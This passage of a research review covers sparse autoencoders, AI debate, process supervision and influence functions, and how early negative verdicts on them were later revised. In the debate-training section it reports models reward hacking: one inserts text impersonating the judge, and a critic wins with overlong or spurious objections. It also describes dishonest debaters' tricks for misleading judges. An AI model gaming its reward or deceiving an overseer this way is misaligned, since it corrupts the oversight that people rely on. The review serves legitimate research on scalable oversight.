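The first prompt's activations become (0, −1). Since *b* is no longer zero, the answer changes, and the researcher may conclude that the model uses this direction to tell the prompts apart. But *a* doesn't affect the answer, and the model doesn't normally use *b*, so the experiment has activated a route that was inactive before.

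Successful steering is therefore not enough to show that a latent is one of the model's own concepts. Researchers also have to check that the latent is active in the right situations, that later parts of the model use it, and that the steering effect does not come from pushing the activations into an unnatural state. Some studies have made these checks for small parts of a model's computation. A complete dictionary is a much more distant goal. Jørgensen and Hansen note that an SAE's latents are not guaranteed to be a complete list, so finding no deception latent does not guarantee that the model will not deceive anyone.

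### Where the questions stand

As of October 2026, the wave has left some reliable answers about current methods and several open questions.

**Settled, for the models tested:**

- Current SAEs do not generally improve on well-tuned linear probes for detecting a property that researchers can already label. This held for two families of models and under several difficult conditions.
- Prompting is better than turning up a single latent at bringing a named concept into a useful reply. Those who defended SAE steering found this too.
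- The text on which a latent is active is a poor guide to what the latent will do in steering.

**Reversed in part:**

- The very low steering scores in the original AxBench underestimated SAEs. Well-chosen latents can do much better, but no one has yet shown that they match LoRA on the same fixed list of concepts.

**Still disputed or unknown:**

- Studies disagree on whether SAEs steer better than other methods that change activations.
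- SAEs may find important things in a model that simpler methods would miss. The evidence so far is mostly from examples, with few fair comparisons.
- Researchers do not know whether the remaining flaws are fixable. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, seemed to Smith and colleagues to have made substantial progress on absorption with a fairly small change to the loss.
- Nobody has shown that an SAE's latents are the model's own concepts, or that a complete dictionary is possible.

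## Which methods were judged failures too early?

Sparse autoencoders steered models better in later tests than in AxBench, so a discouraging first comparison can be misleading. Debate, process supervision and influence functions followed a similar pattern over a longer period: each looked weak in an early test, and researchers later reported better results.

The first verdict on a method can be correct even if the method gets better results later. The verdict was *wrong* if repeating the same test on the same models gives a different result. It was *right about a narrower question* if the original result holds but the method does well on a different test. It was *overtaken* if the method passes the original test only with more capable models. A wrong verdict calls for more careful experiments, a narrow one for more modest conclusions, and an overtaken one for retesting every few years.

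### Debate and the error nobody can find

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to win such debates, to supervise them on problems too complicated for people to judge directly. The method should reward honesty if refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

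Suppose an answer rests on two claims, each of those rests on two more, and so on for ten levels. The bottom level has 1,024 claims, too many for a judge to check. But a debater who knows where the argument is wrong can pick the faulty claim at each level, so the judge has to check only one claim at the bottom. Irving and his co-authors drew an analogy with complexity theory. A judge with limited time who works alone can answer only questions in the class NP, where a correct answer has a proof short enough to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could answer any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger.

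The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" was very small. Two agents competed to influence an image classifier that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The first serious setback came from debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described tests with human debaters and judges, including many debates about physics questions. Dishonest debaters kept finding tricks, and the team kept changing the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something vague and decide later what it had meant. For AI debaters, the remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made a statement. The opponent could then question the copy, which would have no access to anything said since.

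One trick, the obfuscated argument, had no remedy. Both debaters know that such an argument must contain an error, but neither knows where. Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. An honest debater cites a test proving that the number is not prime. A dishonest one picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can also reply that the proof of the test must contain an error, and that she can't find it either.

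In the ten-level tree, an honest debater who has to guess the faulty branch at every level has a 1/2¹⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of reaching the error. The judge nearly always sees a true claim at the end, just as she would if the whole argument were sound. Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would fool anyone, but they believed they could build similar arguments for every physics question they had studied. They called their earlier hopes for debate overly optimistic. They concluded that a judge should trust an argument if it is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few, not that debate was useless.

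In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered a partial answer called prover–estimator debate, in which one side breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, as long as the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in those estimates. Experiments are still needed to find out whether the important arguments meet that condition in practice.

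### Two null results with human judges

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether opposing arguments help people at all. They used QuALITY, a collection of difficult questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, writers argued for a right and a wrong answer in up to 500 characters and attached short quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. The workers did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments.

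Parrish and colleagues warned that this was not strong evidence against debate in general, and suggested that the two sides might need to answer each other. Six months later they tested that idea in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Writers added counter-arguments, and selected judges had up to five minutes for each decision. The judges were slightly less accurate with arguments and counter-arguments (72.2%) than without them (74.8%), though the difference was not statistically significant. This time the team concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading-comprehension questions.

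### The same questions with the story hidden

Thirteen months after that, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took questions from the same collection and found a clear benefit from debate. They had changed several things at once. Judges saw only the parts of the story that debaters chose to quote. Most of the debaters were on New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate, so a debater who lied always risked another round in which the opponent exposed the lie.

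Michael and colleagues also used a different baseline, *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time.

The judges' confidence was less impressive. After each debate, a judge scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where *p* is the probability she gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped there would score −1. The average was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human consultancies. Even with debate, judges therefore did only slightly better on this score than if they had refused to commit themselves, because the formula punishes confident mistakes severely.

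Debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 argued instead of humans. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters, often repeated itself, and was bad at defending wrong answers.

Three months after this null result, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported a positive one in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the newer GPT-4-Turbo, had it write 16 versions of each argument, and had another model pick the most persuasive. The table compares these studies, all of which used QuALITY questions with two possible answers.

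| Study | Judges | Access to the story | Judges alone | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | Up to 5 minutes | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Quotations only | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People | Quotations only | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Quotations only | 48% | 54% | 76% |
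| Khan and colleagues | People | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The figure of about 50% for Michael's judges comes from the probabilities they gave before hearing any arguments. Parrish's judges could search the story themselves and got three quarters of the answers right without help. Judges in the later studies could do little more than guess, so debaters had much more to tell them. Some of the revival therefore came from making judges more dependent on the debaters.

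That may be a fair model of a person overseeing a system that knows far more than she does. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters' arguments were selected more strongly for persuasiveness, but less accurate when the same was done for consultants. This supports debate more than the accuracy figures do, because persuasive skill evidently helped the side with the truth, as long as both sides were skilled.

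### Does debate improve judgement or just supply information?

If debate mainly passes on hidden facts, it should stop helping when the judge can see everything. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker models to judge stronger ones on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate did better than consultancy on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, but it brought little or no advantage on the other tasks. Giving the judge the article worked better than debate.

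Kenton's team noted that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, since half the consultants argue for a wrong answer. They also ran versions in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, chose which answer to defend. Judges believed consultants about equally often whether the consultants had chosen the right or wrong answer, but were much better at resisting a debater who had chosen the wrong one.

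These results make the null results of 2022 look less like a fluke. Parrish's judges had some access to the text, and debate did not help them much. Two years later, in experiments with far more data and different judges, debate again did little for judges who had the same information as the debaters.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a form of debate in which one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. All of them could see the whole problem. In three of five pairs of models, the critic made the judge substantially better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, mostly by stopping it from approving wrong ones. Debate had no detectable effect in the other two pairs.

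Pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument made no difference, so a single independent criticism gave nearly all the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs also contained the most capable models. But the result suggests that some early failures of AI debate may have come from critics that had nothing useful to add.

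### Training on debates

All these studies used debate to help a judge decide, whereas Irving proposed training AI systems on the judge's decisions. An early attempt at this, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reported that on hard questions judges were right 65.7% of the time with trained debaters and 56.7% with a single trained consultant. With two consultants arguing for opposite answers, judges were right 62.0% of the time, so hearing both sides accounted for more than half of the gain.

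In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate can keep a model honest while it trains. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they had one model play two roles. As Alice, it solved mathematics problems, and as Bob, it argued that Alice's solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If Alice won six of the eight votes, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The team knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

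Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. She inserted comments that impersonated it, and by 60% of the way through training she did so in almost every solution. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and it stayed near the peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because someone training a model on questions without known answers can't see when to stop.

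The critic, Bob, also cheated when he had no word limit. He wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also stopped him from explaining subtle errors properly. The team expects debate training to usually end with a player exploiting the judge unless the rules restrict the players. They also note that Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, in which accuracy improved while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

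Human judges have their own weaknesses. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about obscure technologies and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not help. Each question had two possible answers, so people went from somewhat worse than guessing to somewhat better. They also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 and seemed to hurt Claude Sonnet 4.

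*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In debates where one debater used an argument designed to exploit a bias, the judges who explained their decisions sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases.

The 2022 null results on debate were correct for short written exchanges read by people who can also consult the text. Their conclusion about reading comprehension in general was too broad, since debate later helped on the same set of questions. The 2023 null result with GPT-4 has probably been superseded, although Khan and colleagues changed both the model and how they selected arguments.

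These experiments barely tested the obfuscated-arguments problem. Michael and colleagues did not find it a significant obstacle, but their debaters could usually settle a question by quoting about 3.5% of a short story. In the 2026 training experiment, the judge could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems by itself. Neither experiment required a judge to trust a huge argument whose error the honest side could not find.

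### Process supervision: rewarding the steps

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. For example, it might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. *Outcome supervision* rewards this solution because the answer is right. *Process supervision* would penalise the crossing out, because people, or a model trained on their judgements, mark every step.

The first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision seemed to favour outcome supervision, the cheaper method. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., DeepMind, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Outcome supervision led to about as many correct final answers and needed fewer labels. From that result alone, a reader could have concluded that process supervision, which requires marking each step, was a waste of money.

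But Uesato and colleagues had also checked the reasoning. To get sound steps, they needed either process supervision or a reward model that had learned to imitate it. Their best methods cut the share of correct answers that contained faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. So process supervision had not failed at its intended purpose, which was to improve the reasoning.

Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that process supervision had an advantage in final answers as well. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), they had a model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and used a reward model to choose one. The process-supervised reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and the outcome-supervised one did so for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer was correct for 69.6%.

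| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Primary-school word problems (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
| Human labels for steps | Roughly 10,000 | About 800,000 |
| What they measured | Final answers and soundness of reasoning | Final answers, after choosing among many solutions |
| Advantage in final answers | Little or none | About 6 percentage points |

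Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference to harder problems, more human feedback and a more capable model. Difficulty matters because harder problems usually take more steps, which makes errors more likely and harder to locate. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, a three-step solution is fully correct 86% of the time, but a 20-step solution only 36%. Step labels show which step was wrong, while a reward model trained only on final answers has to infer it.

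The comparison was not perfectly controlled because the two main reward models were trained on different sets of solutions. The team therefore ran smaller experiments with matched data, and process supervision still performed better. However, they did not use the rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions.

The next reversal came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely with rewards for correct final answers and listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and they warned that the model would learn to exploit the reward model. In 2026, Kenton's debate experiment used rewards for correct final answers as its approximate upper limit.

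Uesato's verdict was right about the narrower question of how to get correct answers to easy problems cheaply. Lightman's result did not settle the matter, because the reward model that is best at choosing among finished solutions may not be the best one for training. The original safety reason for marking steps also still holds despite R1's success. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on final answers, including their own, can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

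### Influence functions: a good answer to a different question

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one example had been missing from its training data. Retraining the model without each example would give a direct answer, but it would be far too expensive. The shortcut is

change in output ≈ (1/N) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

where *N* is the number of training examples, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the removed example, which points against that example's pull on the model's parameters, ∇f measures how the output responds to the parameters, and *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves around the finished model.

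This works well in a very simple model. Suppose a model's only parameter is set to the average of ten numbers. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. For this model, *H* and ∇f are both 1, and ∇L is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing the 14 would change the output by −0.9. The average of the other nine numbers is 4, so the actual change is −1.

Influence functions are less reliable for neural networks. The loss is nearly flat in many directions, so *H* has eigenvalues close to zero, and dividing by them magnifies small errors. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the estimates with actual retraining. They were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and their quality varied with the network's design, its training and the output being examined. If the purpose of an influence function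 is to predict the result of retraining, this was a serious failure.

Bae and colleagues questioned the use of influence functions to predict the result of retraining without an example in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). The formula starts from the finished model and assumes that it barely changes, but a network retrained from scratch can end up very different for reasons that have little to do with the missing example. Bae and colleagues defined another quantity that matches this assumption, which is how the trained network would change if it adjusted its fit to one example while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. Influence functions often approximated that quantity well, even where they predicted the result of retraining poorly.

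Basu's measurements remained correct, so the early verdict was right about the narrower question of whether the method could predict the results of retraining. Some of the uses people had in mind, such as finding mislabelled examples, didn't require that prediction.

Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic then made the method practical for much larger models by using an approximation of *H* that took less compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The texts that most influenced a small model's reply often just shared words with it, while those that most influenced larger models' replies were more often related in meaning. One limitation was that a training text's influence fell to nearly zero when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases.

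For models of this size, Grosse and colleagues could not check the estimates by retraining, and later checks have had mixed results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested them on practical tasks, such as finding the harmful examples in a fine-tuning dataset, and they did poorly in most settings. The paper attributed this partly to errors in approximating *H*, but also argued that a change in a model's parameters may be a bad guide to a change in its behaviour. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom traced the effect of each example back through the training run itself and predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly in their tests. This needs much more computation than the classical approximation, because it requires going back through training for each output of interest. It shows that Basu's original question has a good answer, though the original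 method does not provide it.

### Why revivals cannot give a rate

None of the three histories contains a clear case of a strictly wrong verdict. Parrish, Uesato and Basu each reported a result that still holds under roughly the conditions tested. Readers' main mistake would have been to apply these results more widely, for example by concluding that debate does not work.

These methods are well known because researchers later revived them, so we can't infer from them that early tests are usually sound and only the conclusions too broad. Suppose that researchers in one field dropped 100 methods after brief tests, that 20 of these would have worked with more effort, and that researchers eventually revived three. Suppose that researchers in another field dropped 1,000 methods, of which only three would have worked, and later revived all three. Both fields have three revivals, but 20% of the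 rejections were mistaken in the first and 0.3% in the second.

Few people write histories of methods that were abandoned and never revived. Kenton and colleagues (2026) briefly mention several. They tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, making Alice write in numbered steps, and using a critic that did not learn, and none of these did better than training without debate. One of them might work with another judge or a larger model, but nobody will know whether the team gave up too soon unless someone tries it again.

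Debate's revival also depended on people who kept working on it. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and later Anthropic, co-wrote both 2022 papers that reported null results and the papers from Michael's and Khan's teams that reported positive ones. A method is less likely to recover if everyone who understands its first test has moved on, as can happen when a research wave ends.

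As with the correction of false claims, researchers could estimate how often they reject good methods only by retesting a random sample of the methods they dropped. The retests would need more data and stronger models than the original tests, or they might repeat the first failure.

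## Can a wave settle anything without agreed success criteria?

Retesting an abandoned method only helps if researchers agree on what a good result would be. They often can't measure what they care about, so they measure something easier and assume the two are correlated. The claim that a method works then depends on both the method scoring well on the measure and the measure tracking the goal. Experiments with the method can establish the first but provide little evidence for the second.

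Suppose that an optimist and a sceptic both give a method a 30% chance of achieving some goal. The optimist is 90% sure that the measure tracks the goal, in which case the method scores well exactly if it works. The sceptic is only 10% sure. Both think that if the measure does not track the goal, the method has a 50% chance of a high score whether it works or not. A wave of papers then proves beyond doubt that the score is high. For someone who gave the measure a probability *t* of tracking the goal,

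P(works | high score) = (0.3t + 0.15(1 − t)) / (0.3t + 0.5(1 − t))

| | Optimist (t = 0.9) | Sceptic (t = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the wave | 30% | 30% |
| After many papers confirm the high score | 89% | 34% |
| After a method known to be useless also gets a high score | 30% | 30% |

The two researchers agreed before the wave and disagree after it, although neither has made a mistake. More papers confirming the score would not help, because both already accept it. A test of the measure would bring them back into agreement. If a useless method also gets a high score, the measure does not track the goal, and both have to return to 30%. The argument over emergent abilities lasted so long partly because researchers disagreed in this way about which metric reflected ability.

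Real measures usually track a goal to some degree, so tests of them are less decisive than in this example. Researchers ran several such tests on the measures they had used to compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mostly after the wave had peaked.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had to keep some of their random starting values. If a measure shows that an SAE has learned meaningful latents, they reasoned, ordinary SAEs should do much better than these restricted ones. They used four measures:

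- *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.
- *Interpretability* is how well a language model can predict where a latent is active from a short description, which another copy of the model wrote after reading examples. Guessing scores 0.5.
- *Sparse probing* is how well a classifier can detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from one latent or a few. Guessing again scores about 0.5.
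- *Causal editing* is how cleanly someone can change one fact by changing latents. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

They restricted the SAEs in three ways. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random writing directions, and the encoder learns to use them. A *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust each writing direction, but the cosine similarity to its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) A *frozen encoder* keeps its random reading directions, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained.

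The best restricted versions almost matched the ordinary SAE. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single restricted version achieved all of these scores, as the results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B show:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
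|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder did well on probing and badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the opposite. Across two designs and three sets of activations, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so training does achieve something. But a good score on one measure is weak evidence of meaningful latents, because an SAE with many random parts can score nearly as well.

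The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers, and in a space that large, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Let *r* be a latent's random starting direction and *f* the direction of some concept, perpendicular to *r*. Training can move the latent to

w = 0.8r + 0.6f

This still has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with *r*, so the restriction allows it, but its similarity with the concept is now 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculated that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of being able to point exactly at a given concept, but it can still be substantially similar to it.

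They also tried stricter limits. A limit of 0.95 lowers the highest possible similarity with the concept to about 0.31. Scores fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 for editing and from 0.66 to 0.64 for single-latent probing, so the SAEs could score fairly well with much less freedom. The encoder could learn freely in all these tests, which probably explains part of the result.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

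Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the artificial activations they had built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were present at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time, based on numbers that researchers don't know for real models.

In the simplest version, every feature was equally common. Three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, which shows that the task was possible. TopK keeps the same number of latents for every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the strict limit leaves an SAE fewer ways to rebuild the activations without recovering the features.

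When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. The designs mostly found the most common features, because those contribute most to reconstruction. A feature for deception may be rare in ordinary text, so these designs might miss it.

TopK had no comparable advantage on real activations, where its restricted versions again scored nearly as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's earlier success was an artefact of the simple artificial data. But they had also argued that the measures they used on real activations can't show whether an SAE has found the right features. If that is true, TopK might still find more of them without scoring any higher. This ambiguity illustrates why the paper presents its results as a criticism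 of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

### An audit of the scoring

Many researchers compare SAEs using SAEBench, a collection of tests released in March 2025. Fourteen months later, Chanin (2026), who had helped write SAEBench, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and criticized much of it.

The most basic check was for *reseed noise*, the variation in a score when nothing about the SAE changes. Evaluations involve random choices, such as which latents to sample, and a random seed determines those choices. Chanin evaluated the same SAE five times with different seeds and calculated the standard deviation *s* of each score. To be 95% confident that two SAEs differ, a researcher who evaluates each of them once needs a gap of at least

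2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and 2.78 is the usual statistical multiplier when the noise is estimated from five runs.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
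| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For the last measure, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another before a single comparison could tell them apart. The noise also matters for Korznikov's result, where the gap of 0.03 on single-latent probing is slightly smaller than the 0.035 in the table. Averaging three training runs, as that team did, makes smaller gaps detectable. Their own test still found no significant difference between those two versions, though a noisy measure can hide a real difference.

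Two measures had a more serious problem. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a probe that has learned a misleading shortcut, such as using gender to predict profession because all the doctors in its training data were men. The researcher removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's lost accuracy returns. *Targeted probe perturbation* uses several probes, such as one for each of four professions. The researcher removes the latents that matter most to one probe, and the score is the damage to that probe minus the average damage to the others.

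Chanin saved SAEs at 28 points in training. When the test removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which, taken literally, would imply that training makes SAEs worse. With the standard setting of ten latents, the spurious correlation removal score still fell for two of the four SAEs.

A falling score might be accurate if training had made SAEs worse at separating concepts. Chanin therefore also used artificial activations with known features, and built a perfect SAE that contained thousands of the true directions and detected exactly when each was present. This perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 latents, SAEs that matched the true features better tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

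The last problem affects anyone who wants to improve SAEs a little at a time. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, which differed in a single setting, with three training seeds each. On nine measures, including single-latent probing on the smaller set of data, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. If a measure chose among four variants at random, the chance of three different winners would be

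(4 × 3 × 2) / 4³ = 37.5%

so this is a common result for a measure that can't distinguish the variants. A researcher who trained each variant once would still see a winner and might publish it. Only 7 of 34 measures differed between variants by more than chance would explain, and four of those were measures of reconstruction. The others were two versions of probing on the 113 datasets, which Kantamneni's team had assembled, and one score for causal editing.

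Different measures also disagreed about which SAE was best. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 across four very different SAEs, but only 0.08, or almost no agreement, across the four similar variants. A wave usually makes progress through many small improvements, which these measures were least reliable at comparing.

The audit did find some support for sparse probing. On the artificial data, scores generally rose with the share of true features that an SAE matched, although they neared their maximum long before the match was perfect. The version with 113 datasets was also much less noisy than the one with five. Researchers can therefore improve a measure if they test it, but they had been using SAEBench to compare SAE designs for over a year before this audit.

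### Reconciling the two studies

Chanin also tested an SAE that was random throughout, and it scored clearly lower on all six measures. This seems to contradict Korznikov's finding that SAEs with random parts do nearly as well as trained ones. A second test by Chanin explains most of the difference. It kept the encoder unchanged but shuffled the writing directions, so each latent had another's.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Shuffled writing directions | Fully random SAE |
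|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, smaller set of data | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling did not change the first three scores, because they depend only on the encoder. Someone who used this SAE to steer a model towards baseball might push it towards cavalry instead, and neither probing nor interpretability would reveal the mistake.

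Korznikov's restricted SAEs always kept a part that could learn. The SAE with a frozen decoder still had a trained encoder, so its strong probing results are not surprising. Its editing score of 0.55 is also much better than the 0.29 of Chanin's shuffled SAE, probably because its encoder had learned to work with the decoder's particular random directions, whereas shuffling breaks the connection between encoder and decoder.

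The results agree closely where the experiments are most alike, even though the studies used different SAEs and somewhat different data. With five latents, Korznikov's frozen encoder lowered the probing score from 0.849 to 0.731, a loss of 0.118, and Chanin's fully random SAE lowered it from 0.858 to 0.744, a loss of 0.114.

Together, the studies suggest that the measures detect learning but also give high scores to SAEs that have learned very little. A fully random SAE scored 0.744 on probing, about two thirds of the way from the score for guessing to the trained SAE's score. With thousands of latents to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Without a random SAE for comparison, a score of 0.74 would look respectable.

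### Reliable scores and different goals

Even a measure without noise could track the wrong thing. A researcher might use an SAE to steer a model, list its concepts or study one latent in detail, and an SAE that is good for one purpose may not be good for another.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by interpretability and by steering score on AxBench. The rankings were only weakly related, with a Kendall correlation of 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in

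(1 + 0.30) / 2 = 65%

of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence about its next token. This improved steering by about half compared with Arad's way of choosing latents, but the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. A wave that used interpretability scores to choose SAEs for steering would therefore often choose the wrong ones.

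The gap is even larger for people who want to study individual latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Many of the SAEBench scores for the SAEs trained on less data were close to those of the full SAE, and some were higher.

To compare the latents themselves, Ghosh and colleagues paired each one with its closest counterpart in the full SAE and counted a strict match only if both its reading and writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. For one BatchTopK SAE, only 2% of latents matched after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. In one weakly matched pair from another design, the latent in the small SAE responded to the word "average" and statistical expressions, while its counterpart responded to mathematical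 formatting and code.

The full SAE is not a perfect standard either. Chanin cites an experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their latents. So a 29% match may be less of a failure than it sounds, but such low overlap between seeds makes it even harder to defend the idea that an SAE reveals the model's own list of concepts. Training on a fraction of the data could still save money for someone who only wants good reconstruction, but anyone planning to publish a claim about a single latent should check whether it appears in another SAE.

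### Two views of what should count

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that researchers should judge their work by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for a goal that matters to safety. A proxy task is good if success on it would make you believe you had made progress towards the goal. The team's earlier work on reducing reconstruction error did not meet this standard, and the researchers think they could not have reached a confident view of SAEs without proxy tasks such as the downstream tests.

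The team wants evidence that people outside interpretability can use. Suppose a researcher claims to have found a model's representation of being tested. Showing that steering with that representation changes how often the model blackmails someone is more convincing than showing that an SAE latent has a plausible label. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of being tested, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

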